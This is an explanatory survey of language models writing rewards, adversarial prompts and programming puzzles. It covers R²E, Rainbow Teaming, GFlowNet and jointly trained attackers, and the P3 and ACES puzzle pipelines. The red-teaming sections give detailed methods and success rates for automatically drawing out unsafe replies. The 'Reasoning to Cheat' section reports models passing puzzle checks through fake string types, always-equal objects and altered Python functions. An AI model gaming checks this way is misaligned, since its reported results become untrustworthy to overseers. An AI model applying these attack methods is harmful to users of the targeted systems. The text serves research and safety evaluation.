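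R²E, by Chang and colleagues, addresses both problems. It keeps the five best rewards from all rounds in a pool, and a new reward enters only if it beats the worst of them. It also gives the language model three sets of instructions: write rewards unlike those in the pool, make small changes to the best reward so that it is more stable, or combine two good rewards. Early rounds mostly use the first set, and the final round doesn't use it at all.

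With the same language model and number of candidates, R²E averaged a normalised score of 2.49 on the six Isaac Gym tasks, compared with Eureka's 1.46. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the cabinet task, where the human reward almost always fails, so even a moderately good reward gets a very high normalised score. On the other five tasks, R²E's lead is much smaller, with an average of 1.36 to Eureka's 1.13. The closest competitor, *RF-Agent* (2026), organises the search as a tree of revisions and averages about 1.26 on those five.

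On the ant task, the score was 7.26 with a pool of five and 3.84 with a pool of 16, because a larger pool lets in weaker rewards for later rounds to build on. Chang and colleagues also found that 40 candidates spread over five rounds did better than 48 over three rounds across three tasks, although the difference was small on one of them. This supports Ma and colleagues' finding that revising rewards is a better use of a budget than writing more of them at once.

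### Rewarding progress through subtasks

Long tasks are difficult for all these methods because a single reward has to guide the learner through several stages. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o divide a task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and then grasping it. GPT-4o then writes one function that identifies the current subtask and another, Φ, that measures overall progress. A single request produces both functions, so the method doesn't search over hundreds of candidates.

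The obvious way to use Φ would be to pay it out as the reward at every step. But a robot that hovered at 0.9 would then collect 0.9 per step for as long as it avoided finishing. Zhang and colleagues reward the change in progress instead:

reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) + bonus if the task is complete

If γ is close to 1, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 earns about 0.3 and slipping back costs about 0.3, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the same progress. The general argument comes from adding up these changes over an episode of T steps. Discounted in the usual way, all the terms in the middle cancel and leave

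γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If progress counts as zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(first state) remains, and the robot's actions can't change it. So the best policy under this reward is also the best policy under the completion bonus alone. This technique, called potential-based shaping, dates from 1999, but having a language model write Φ is new.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that the form of the reward matters. When they used progress directly as the reward, the learner's total reward kept rising, but its success rate rose at first and then fell. When they rewarded the change in progress instead, training was stable. On two of the hardest tasks, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their method succeeded almost every time, while the other methods they tested, including Text2Reward, had success rates below 15%. They didn't test Eureka.

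The guarantee concerns only the best possible policy and doesn't ensure that a learner will find it, so a badly written Φ can still slow training. It also depends on the completion bonus, which requires someone to define when the task is complete. If the test for the package task checks only where the package ends up, throwing it there still earns the bonus.

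## How Rainbow Teaming has language models write adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts test a finished language model, called the target, and are written to elicit unsafe replies from it. Developers call this red teaming, and people originally did it by hand. A language model can write prompts much faster, but one trained to succeed usually repeats whatever works best. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, keeps a separate place in an archive for each kind of attack, so one successful prompt can't replace prompts of other kinds.

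### Early red teaming with language models

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller classifier labeled each of the chatbot's answers as offensive or not. Gopher wrote half a million questions from only a short instruction to list them. The attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts that draw an unsafe reply, was 3.7%, which still produced more than 18,000 offensive replies.

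The researchers then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning. If the classifier gave a probability p that an answer was offensive, the reward was −log(1 − p), which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, to keep it from settling on a single question. With the weakest of three penalties, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive answers, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept rewording one hypothetical question that worked. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human testers.

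Perez and colleagues measured variety with self-BLEU. BLEU scores how many short word sequences two texts share, and self-BLEU compares each prompt in a collection with the others. Scores range from near 0, when the prompts have hardly any phrases in common, to near 1, when they are almost identical. Self-BLEU misses similarity in meaning, so two prompts that use the same trick in different words look unrelated.

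*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) rewarded its attacker, a version of GPT-2, partly for variety, because earlier prompt generators had collapsed in this way. The reward was higher when the prompts in a batch had dissimilar embeddings.

### One update of the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues adapt MAP-Elites, the archive method described in the first section, and keep every model's weights fixed during the search, including the attacker's. The archive is a grid with ten categories of risk along one side, such as fraud and cybercrime, and ten styles of attack along the other, such as slang and role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt and the target's reply to it.

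In the following example, prompt A is in the cell for fraud and role play, and prompt B is in the cell for cybercrime and slang.

1. The system picks A at random from the archive and picks B's cell as the destination. It favours destinations whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites A twice, once to change the risk to cybercrime and once to change the style to slang. The result is prompt C.
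3. A filter measures the overlap between C and A, and discards C if their BLEU score is too high.
4. The target replies to C.
5. Another language model, the judge, reads the replies to B and C, but not the prompts, and decides which reply is more harmful. It does this several times with the replies in different orders, and the majority decides.
6. If C wins, it replaces B. Prompt A stays in its own cell.

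Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, acts as both mutator and judge.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, the system chooses the cell before generating the prompt. It therefore needs no classifier to sort prompts, and it targets categories that the mutator seldom produces by itself. But the search never checks whether C uses slang, so a full grid doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks.

### Why the judge compares replies

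Rainbow Teaming chooses between prompts by comparing the replies they produce, rather than scoring each reply for harmfulness and keeping the prompt with the highest score. Samvelyan and colleagues had three reasons for this choice. Language models' judgements match people's more often when they compare two replies than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, no better prompt can score higher. A search that maximises a score may also exploit the scorer's mistakes.

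Rainbow Teaming also tested a version that replaced the judge with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that gives the probability that a reply is unsafe. Llama Guard rated the resulting archive as more successful than the one built with the judge, but GPT-4, which had played no part in the search, rated it as less successful. The search had apparently found prompts that raised Llama Guard's scores without making the replies more harmful, which is a form of reward hacking. The Llama Guard version also made few changes to the archive once the scores approached 1, while the version with the judge kept replacing prompts.

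A judge that compares replies can make systematic mistakes too, and the search will favour prompts that win because of those mistakes. The reported success rates therefore come from GPT-4 and Llama Guard instead of the judge. GPT-4 is the more independent of the two, because the system uses Llama Guard's scores to find the weak cells in step 1.

### What the search found

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for the larger versions of Llama 2.

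These rates aren't comparable with the 3.7% and 40% from 2022. Perez and colleagues counted every question that their models wrote, but the 92% covers only the prompts that the search kept. Each iteration handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a full run produces 32,000 or more candidates for 100 places. The result shows that the search can find a working prompt for nearly every combination of risk and style, but it is little evidence of how often a typical candidate works.

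The success rate also depends heavily on the target's instructions. When Samvelyan and colleagues put Llama 2's original safety instructions in front of every prompt, the success rate against the 7B model fell from 92% to 51%. By then, those instructions were no longer standard, because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

The full method did better than two simpler searches, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that a prompt found for one kind of attack is a useful starting point for others. Reusing earlier questions also helped when the researchers used the method to write trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. It filled 97% of the archive, compared with 90% when every question started from scratch, and produced more varied questions.

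The filter in step 3 discards about a quarter of the rewritten prompts. The table compares archives built with and without this filter. The compression ratio is how many times smaller the text becomes when a standard program removes repetition.

| | Success rate | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the archive fills up with near-copies of a few very effective prompts. The filter lowers the success rate by seven percentage points but roughly halves the repetition. That is worthwhile for a developer who wants to find weaknesses, since a hundred copies of one prompt reveal only one weakness.

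Prompts found by attacking one model also worked on others, at about half the original rate on average, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found by attacking Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time against GPT-4o, a commercial model not used in the search, while those found by attacking Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time against Llama 2. Prompts that defeat a well-defended model generally also work on weaker ones, but the reverse is much less common. These rates are somewhat generous, because a prompt counted as successful if any of four replies was unsafe.

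### Fine-tuning on the prompts

A developer can use the archive to make the target safer. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They had a larger model write safe refusals to 1,200 of them and trained the target to imitate those refusals. The success rate of the other 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The target's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and its helpfulness score also fell slightly.

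The researchers then ran a fresh search against the improved model, and the success rate climbed back to 39%.

The two figures differ because the 300 prompts, though new to the model, came from the same search method and the same target as the training prompts. The 0.3% therefore mainly shows that the model had learned to refuse familiar attacks. The fresh search could find attacks that the training had missed. Real attackers can also adapt, so 39% is a better guide to the remaining risk. Testing a defence only on stored prompts is likely to make it look much stronger than it is.

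Still, a fall from 92% to 39% is a real improvement for one round of training. Samvelyan and colleagues expected alternating between searches and training to reduce the rate further, but they didn't test this. A longer search or a better mutator might also produce a rate above 39%.

Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models. A search against the 8-billion-parameter version still reached an attack success rate of about 92%.

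### How reliable the success rates are

Four of the paper's authors labelled 100 replies as safe or unsafe and agreed with each other 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, so Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that the two models were adequate substitutes for human judges.

That conclusion is reasonable for large differences, such as the fall from 92% to 39%, but not for small ones. The authors judged about 70% of the replies unsafe on average. Two people who each picked 70% of the replies at random would agree 58% of the time, so 83% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The raters also differed in strictness. On the same 100 replies, GPT-4 counted 66 successes and Llama Guard 77. A gap of a few points between two methods or two targets may therefore depend on the choice of classifier.

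The problem was larger in the cybersecurity test, where the search looked for prompts that would make a model write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. The automatic classifier counted every prompt in the archive as a success for all four targets. Human experts put the rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller targets and 80% for the two larger ones. In this test, the search chose prompts with the same kind of classifier that the researchers used to count successes. A prompt wrongly classified as a success would therefore have both survived the search and raised the reported rate. The experts reviewed only one run, but their figures are more reliable than the classifier's.

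The success rate depends even more on how success is defined. In the main test, GPT-4 acts as a judge and counts any unsafe reply as a success. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each. The target model had four chances to give a harmful reply to each prompt, but the benchmark's own classifier counted only 8 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, and Llama Guard counted 66. PAIR, an earlier method designed to elicit specific behaviours, did worse. With the same language model writing the prompts, it had 1 and 14 successes from 2,000 prompts according to the same two classifiers. Rainbow Teaming is thus good at finding many ways in which a model is unsafe, but much less good at eliciting a particular harmful reply.

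### Why training for success narrows the attacks

By 2026, many researchers had returned to training the attacker with reinforcement learning. A trained attacker can learn tricks that a frozen mutator would never propose, and after training it can produce new prompts with little compute. But the problem from 2022 also returned.

This happens because the attacker is rewarded for success but not for variety. Suppose it knows one approach that succeeds 60% of the time and several others that succeed 50% of the time. If it uses the best approach for a share p of its prompts, its average success rate is 0.5 + 0.1p, which is highest when p is 1. The attacker should therefore eventually abandon the other approaches, even though they work almost as well. Models trained to write their own practice tasks can narrow in a similar way, as the section on Absolute Zero explains.

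One remedy is to train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed, with rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the network should produce them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the attacker towards producing only the first.

Those percentages come from dividing each reward by the total, 1.6. With real prompts, nobody can compute the total, because there are far too many possible prompts. The usual method estimates it during training, and bad estimates make training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the total by comparing prompts in pairs. For prompts y₁ and y₂, training minimises

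[log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

where π is the attacker's probability of writing a prompt and R is its reward. The total cancels out of both ratios. For rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the expression is zero when the attacker is exactly four times as likely to write the first prompt as the second.

Two further changes deal with unreliable rewards. Training ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference could be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable words, because the safety classifier sometimes gives gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. Without any safeguard against this, the attacker learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks.

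Each method in the table produced 1,024 prompts. To count distinct attacks, Kwon and colleagues grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted the groups. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm from earlier sections.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a reward for novelty | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
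| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO's prompts amounted to three attacks, which shows how little we can learn from a success rate alone. The count of 134 is less exact than it looks, because it depends on how similar prompts must be to be grouped together. The target model was also very small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the target on each method's prompts and attacked them again. Rainbow Teaming's attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against the copy trained on its own prompts, but Stable-GFlowNet's attacks on that copy succeeded 83.2% of the time. Rainbow Teaming succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. Like the 0.3% and 39% figures, these results suggest that fine-tuning protects a model mainly against the kinds of attack in its training data.

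### Training the attacker and defender together

Another idea is to train the target as well. As the target learns to refuse one attack, the attacker has to find another, which might keep the attacker's prompts varied and make the target safer.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) alternated between training an attacker and a defender with GRPO, the training method described in the first section. The attacker received a higher reward when the defender's replies were harmful, and the defender received a higher reward when they were harmless. The defender also trained on harmless requests and was rewarded for helpful answers, since it could otherwise have learned to refuse everything. The attacker trained alone first, because an untrained attacker's prompts were so easy to resist that the defender learned little from them.

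Training reduced the attack success rate against the defender, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The defender still answered 93.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 95.6% before training. It improved less on a collection of older jailbreaks in a different style, where the rate fell from 39.3% to 24.0%.

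A possible reason is that the attacker had again settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that keep a model's choice of words more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. These results make sense, since a model can vary its words without changing its strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

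Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *TriPlay-RL*. They took turns training an attacker, a defender and a model that evaluates replies, and they penalised the attacker for prompts that resembled its earlier successes. They then removed the joint training, the penalty or both. The diversity score in the table combines self-BLEU with embedding similarity, and a higher score means more varied prompts. The last two columns give success rates against two 8-billion-parameter models, one easy to attack (a Llama-based model from Nvidia) and one harder (Llama 3.1).

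| Attacker's training | Diversity | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Joint training only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker that had neither joint training nor the penalty repeated almost the same template every time. That template nearly always worked on the easier target and almost never on the harder one, so a developer who looked only at the success rate on the easier target would have picked the worst attacker. Joint training seems to have preserved variety more than the penalty did, but Tan and colleagues measured variety at only one point in training.

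### What the November 2026 measurements found

Two studies from November 2026 followed variety throughout training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen2.5 attacker with 14 billion parameters and a smaller defender together, and rewarded the attacker only for success. After every update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. The study measured the average distance between the embeddings of prompts for the same request and divided it by the distance for the untrained attacker:

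diversity retained = average distance now / average distance before training

In one run, the distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the attacker retained 60% of its original diversity. On a final set of fresh prompts, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63%. The share of requests for which the first prompt succeeded rose from almost zero to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successful prompts early in training and 63% at the end.

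In two runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before falling, so an early check would have missed the decline. Part of the decline may come from length, because the prompts got longer, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the attackers retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Training stopped after the measurements had fallen below the study's threshold, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

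The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. It compared joint training with training against a frozen defender, and with joint training at half the attacker's usual learning rate.

| Training | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
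| Joint, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Joint training delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Researchers who stopped after 12 updates would have concluded that joint training protects variety, which may help explain the result of Tan and colleagues. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Tava's defender took only about 12 small training steps in each update, and a defender that changed more might have forced the attacker to keep exploring. Each row is also a single run, and the first two runs differed by 0.16 after two updates even though their settings had been identical until then.

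The records match what a reward for success alone would be expected to produce. From the first update, successful prompts were more alike than the attacker's prompts as a whole. Late in joint training, more than 80% of prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time and prompts with other openings 52%, so the attacker had largely given up approaches that worked almost as well. Because Tava didn't change the reward, this is strong circumstantial evidence of the cause but not proof.

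The overlap in three-word sequences between prompts for the same request hardly changed during training, even as the prompts' embeddings moved closer together. Measures of variety that count shared word sequences, such as self-BLEU, could therefore miss this kind of narrowing. Embeddings have weaknesses too, including that length affects them, and neither study had people sort the prompts by strategy.

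### How newer models fare

The newest commercial model attacked in these studies is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker directly against it, without training GPT-4.1 itself. The attacker succeeded about 79% of the time with a single prompt and 90% to 91% of the time when it could continue for up to five turns. Before this training, the same model succeeded 23% to 33% of the time with a single prompt. Models whose safety training had been removed succeeded at most 55% of the time, so willingness to write harmful text is not enough to make a model a good attacker.

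Stable-GFlowNet's prompts succeeded about half the time against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, although the attacker had trained only against the 1.5-billion-parameter target. Tan and colleagues' attacker succeeded 68% of the time against Qwen3-8B, another open model.

A success rate depends on the attacker and the judge as much as on the target. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, 61% to 72% of single prompts succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, but only 6.6% did in those of Tan and colleagues, who used different requests and a different judge. None of these studies attacked the strongest models of late 2026, whose performance is hard to predict from results for older or much smaller models. A credible estimate would need a new search for adversarial prompts against each model, with people checking a sample of the replies.

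## Programming puzzles written and solved by the same model

A programming puzzle comes with its own test, so a language model can write puzzles, attempt them and train on its correct solutions without a person or another model grading them. Adversarial prompts need a judge, and judges disagree about whether a prompt has succeeded.

*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a format in which each puzzle is a function f that takes a proposed answer and returns True or False. The solver reads the code of f and looks for an answer y that makes f(y) = True. Usually the solver writes a second function, g, to compute the answer, so the test becomes f(g()) = True.

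### An easy puzzle and a harder one

Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produced both of the puzzles below, along with their solutions, for Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*. The easy one is a simple equation:

```
def f(c):
    return c + 50000 == 174653

def g():
    return 174653 - 50000
```

The harder one, slightly simplified here, asks for a piece of text:

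```
def f(x):
    words = ["Hello", "there", "you!"]
    return x == x[::-1] and all(x.count(w) == 4600 for w in words)

def g():
    half = "Hello" * 4600 + "there" * 4600 + "you!" * 4600
    return half + half[::-1]
```

In Python, `x[::-1]` is x written backwards. The text must read the same in both directions and contain each of the three words exactly 4,600 times. The solution writes out all the copies and then adds the same text in reverse, which adds no further copies because the words are spelled backwards. The answer is 128,800 characters long.

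Programming problems in English can be ambiguous, and the hidden test cases that contests use may miss a wrong solution. With a puzzle, the solver can run f to find out at once whether an answer is correct. There is no answer key, so an answer that the puzzle's writer never thought of is also accepted if it satisfies f. Checking can also be easy when solving is very hard. One of Schuster and colleagues' puzzles asks for a factor of a 60-digit number, which takes an advanced algorithm to find but only one division to check.

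That puzzle belongs to P3, a collection of 397 problems that Schuster and colleagues released with the format. It ranges from one-line exercises to the Tower of Hanoi and unsolved problems in mathematics. In 2021, Codex solved up to 18% of the problems with one try each and 80% with 1,000 tries each. The format excludes tasks that code can't check, such as those that depend on common sense or the content of an image.

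However, f can't show whether a puzzle is worth solving. As Haluptzok and colleagues point out, anybody could produce trillions of addition puzzles, but they would be useless outside arithmetic. The researchers read some of the generated puzzles and found many that were dull or confused. In one, the solution must be triangles with a perimeter of 5, but that number is named `side`. The puzzle also has a faulty second condition, which only a single triangle can pass, because the condition then has nothing to test. An interpreter accepts this solution just as it would accept a solution to a good puzzle.

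### The 2022 pipeline

Haluptzok and colleagues took 155 puzzles from P3 for training and set aside 228 for testing. Their learners were three versions of GPT-Neo, an open language model, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each model was also the generator of its own training data, in rounds of five steps:

1. The system puts a random sample of the training puzzles into a prompt, without solutions, and the model continues the list with new ones.
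2. Ordinary code removes duplicates, puzzles that aren't valid Python and puzzles with trivial answers. If the answer is a whole number, the code tries everything from −10 to 100. If it is text, the code tries a few short words such as "cat". About half of the puzzles drop out here.
3. The model attempts each remaining puzzle 128 times, with five worked examples in its prompt.
4. A Python interpreter runs every attempt, with a time limit of one second. The system keeps up to eight correct solutions per puzzle and prefers the shortest.
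5. The model trains on the resulting pairs of puzzles and solutions.

The easy puzzle above passes step 2 because its answer, 124,653, is outside the range that the code tries.

The 128 attempts let the model learn from puzzles it rarely solves. If it solves a puzzle 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. With a single attempt per puzzle, the training data would consist mostly of puzzles the model already solves reliably.

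The GPT-Neo models generated puzzle-solution pairs in two rounds. The first round was slow because the models wrote many invalid puzzles and solutions, and it produced 25,000 pairs per model. Training on those pairs made the models much more productive, and each generated a million pairs in the second round. The researchers could not fine-tune Codex, so they used it only as a generator, and it wrote a million pairs in a single round.

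### What success within 100 attempts measures

The main results use pass@100, the share of test puzzles that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. To reduce the role of luck, Haluptzok and colleagues collected 256 solutions to each puzzle and estimated the result from those. If c of n solutions are correct, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

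where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 256 and k = 100, a puzzle that the model solves once counts as 0.39, and one that it solves three times counts as 0.78. Pass@100 therefore gives a lot of credit for rare successes and is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works.

The table gives results for the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters after training on different collections.

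| Training data | Pairs | Solutions checked | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 7.5% |
| Human puzzles, solved by Codex | 635 | Yes | 10.5% |
| Pairs from the 125M model | 1 million | Yes | 15.4% |
| Pairs from the 1.3B model | 1 million | Yes | 18.9% |
| Its own pairs | 1 million | Yes | 20.6% |
| Pairs from Codex | 1 million | No | 21.5% |
| Pairs from Codex | 1 million | Yes | 38.2% |

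### Separating checking, a stronger model and volume

The effect of checking is clearest for Codex, which wrote both collections in the last two rows. They have the same number of pairs, but the interpreter checked only one. Checking raised the result from 21.5% to 38.2%. Some of that gain may come from better puzzles as well as correct solutions, because the check also removes every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, including impossible ones.

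Using a stronger generator helped about as much as checking the pairs. When trained on checked pairs, the model reached 20.6% with its own and 38.2% with Codex's. This could be because Codex solved harder puzzles, wrote better code or wrote a wider variety of puzzles. Haluptzok and colleagues sorted samples of puzzles into eight groups and measured how evenly they were spread, on a scale where 3 is perfectly even. Puzzles from the smallest GPT-Neo scored 2.28, those from the largest 2.60 and those from Codex 2.69, compared with 2.85 for P3.

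The model scored 20.6% after training on its own checked pairs and 21.5% after training on unchecked pairs from Codex, so for this model, checking pairs with a Python interpreter made up for most of the difference between it and a far stronger generator. The model also doubled its score by training on pairs from a generator about a twentieth of its size, so that gain can't have come from copying a better programmer. Part of it may have come from practice with the puzzle format, since the training pairs had the same layout as the test.

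The effect of the number of training pairs is harder to isolate. The low score of 10.5% with human puzzles doesn't show that they are less useful for training than generated ones, because that collection had only 635 solutions to 95 puzzles, and Codex wrote the solutions. The pipeline's two rounds give better evidence that more pairs of the same kind bring diminishing returns. Most of the improvement evidently came from the first 25,000 pairs, and the million pairs of the second round added only a little. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there because another round would have cost too much for the likely gain.

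The improvement was also concentrated in easier puzzles. After training on Codex's checked pairs, the model solved roughly 64% of the puzzles that ask for the inverse of a simple operation, but about 7% of classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Each type had only about a dozen puzzles, so these figures are rough.

It is also unclear how original the generated puzzles were. Fewer than 1% were duplicates, but some closely resembled human-written ones. In the most extreme case, a puzzle about choosing postage stamps differed from a training puzzle only in its list of stamp values. A much more sophisticated puzzle was equivalent to a problem from Advent of Code, an annual online contest, and that problem may have been in Codex's original training data.

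### How ACES searches for varied and difficult puzzles

The 2022 pipeline uses the same 155 examples for every prompt and has no mechanism for making puzzles harder or more varied from one round to the next. *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed examples with a growing archive, as in the quality-diversity methods described in the first section. The archive's features are the programming skills that a puzzle requires, such as recursion or sorting. A language model labels each puzzle with these skills because code can't easily detect them.

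The first version of ACES used ten skills, and its only goal was to fill as many cells as possible. GPT-3.5 wrote and labelled the puzzles. These puzzles were more varied than the 2022 method's, by skill and on most of the other measures that Pourcel and colleagues tried. But when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each collection, the 2022 method's puzzles gave the best results on P3's test set, even though they were the least varied.

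Variety alone did not make the generated puzzles better training material, possibly because they had moved away from the original format. In many of them, f did most of the computing and g only supplied a few values, so a model that trained on them would get little practice in solving problems. The 2022 method also stayed closer to P3's own puzzles, which helps on a P3 test.

The 2024 version added difficulty as a second aim and increased the number of skills to 20, with up to five per puzzle. That makes 21,699 possible combinations. The search repeats these steps:

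1. Choose a combination of skills as the target, for example recursion with graph theory.
2. Take three difficult puzzles from nearby cells and put them in the prompt, with their skills and difficulty scores.
3. Ask the generator for five harder puzzles that require exactly the target skills.
4. Have a solver attempt each new puzzle 50 times, and drop those that it never solves.
5. Label the skills that each remaining puzzle requires and add it to the matching cell.

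The difficulty score is the solver's failure rate:

difficulty = 100 × (1 − correct attempts / 50)

A puzzle that the solver gets right four times in 50 scores 92. The prompt asks for scores between 90 and 100, meaning puzzles the solver gets right at most five times. Dropping puzzles it never solves removes impossible ones, but also removes solvable ones that are too hard for it, so the solver's ability limits how hard the archive's puzzles can become.

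A puzzle that misses its target can still be useful, because it is stored in the cell that matches its own labels. Rainbow Teaming instead puts a prompt in the target cell whether or not it fits. The model's labels for puzzles sometimes omitted skills, especially those involving geometry or data structures such as queues, as Pourcel and colleagues found when they labelled 60 puzzles from the first version by hand.

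### How hard the puzzles are, and whether they teach more

ACES generated puzzles for about 700 combinations of skills, far more than the methods it was compared with but only about 3% of the possible total. Many of the remaining combinations may not make sensible puzzles. Eleven models solved an average of 19% of the problems from ACES, compared with about 60% of those in existing benchmarks.

A low score can mean that puzzles are obscure instead of demanding, so the drop alone doesn't show that ACES makes good tests. Whether the puzzles rank models sensibly is more informative. Pourcel, the lead author, reports in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models (ACES)* (2025) that scores on ACES puzzles correlate more closely with scores on LiveCodeBench than with scores on HumanEval. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent problems that models are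 unlikely to have seen in training, while HumanEval is an older set that many have probably seen. According to Oudeyer, in *Open-ended generation of diverse solvable coding problems with autotelic generative models*, the correlation is about as high as that between good human-made benchmarks. Both men helped to develop ACES, but other people made the tests they compare it with.

One of the published puzzles is hard but not original. The player and a simple program take turns removing objects from six piles, and the player wins by taking the last object. This is the game of Nim, and P3 already had a puzzle about beating a computer opponent at it.

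The later version also gave a better training result. Models trained on ACES puzzles did better on difficult test sets than models trained on puzzles from other generators, and their lead grew as the tests got harder. This is compatible with the disappointing result from 2023, because the earlier search ignored difficulty and the test was P3, which has many easy puzzles. Harder puzzles seem to prepare models better for hard tests, but there is no good evidence that they prepare models better in general.

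### When an answer tricks the puzzle

Newer models have shown that these puzzles can be solved with tricks. In *Reasoning to Cheat*, Pourcel (2026) used ACES with several models that reason at length before they answer, and selected 250 of the hardest puzzles. About 80 open models then attempted each puzzle ten times. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so well that he inspected its solutions and found that more than 10% were tricks.

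One puzzle requires a three-character string that appears more than eight times in the digits of 8²⁸⁸⁸. A model answered with the single character "8" in a custom string type whose length function always returns 3. Other solutions returned an object that counts as equal to everything, or altered Python's own functions before the checking function f ran. In each case f returned True even though the answer didn't solve the puzzle as intended.

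Pourcel had never seen this in the 2024 experiments. In every family of models he compared, the version that reasons at length produced at least twice as many tricks as the ordinary one, and typically about 3.5 times as many. The largest ratios start from very low numbers. Microsoft's ordinary Phi-4 produced 5 tricks in 2,500 attempts and the reasoning version produced 102, which is still only 4%. Most of the 80 models rarely used tricks.

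The counts come from a program that looks for suspicious code. It classified all 96 hand-labelled examples correctly, but Pourcel had refined it on such examples, so it may do worse on new kinds of tricks. After he removed the tricks it found, the best model solved 63.5% of the puzzles per attempt.

Tricks can also corrupt the set of puzzles. ACES keeps a puzzle only if a solver has made f return True, which a trick can do even when the puzzle has no real solution. A few of the 250 puzzles can be solved only with a trick, including one that asks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The same could happen in training, and the model would then learn the tricks from its own solutions that were marked correct.

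Much of this looks preventable. Schuster and colleagues supplied code in 2021 for converting answers to plain text and back. If g ran in a separate program and f received only the converted answer, the fake string would arrive as an ordinary "8" with a length of 1, and changes g made to Python's functions wouldn't affect f. Separating the two wouldn't help if f itself contained a mistake.

### CreativeBench: generated tasks as a test of originality

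A puzzle's function f does not distinguish unusual correct answers from routine ones. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses generated coding tasks to measure whether models find unusual solutions. The 1,859 tasks are ordinary programming problems with tests, and GPT-4.1 developed them from 196 existing problems.

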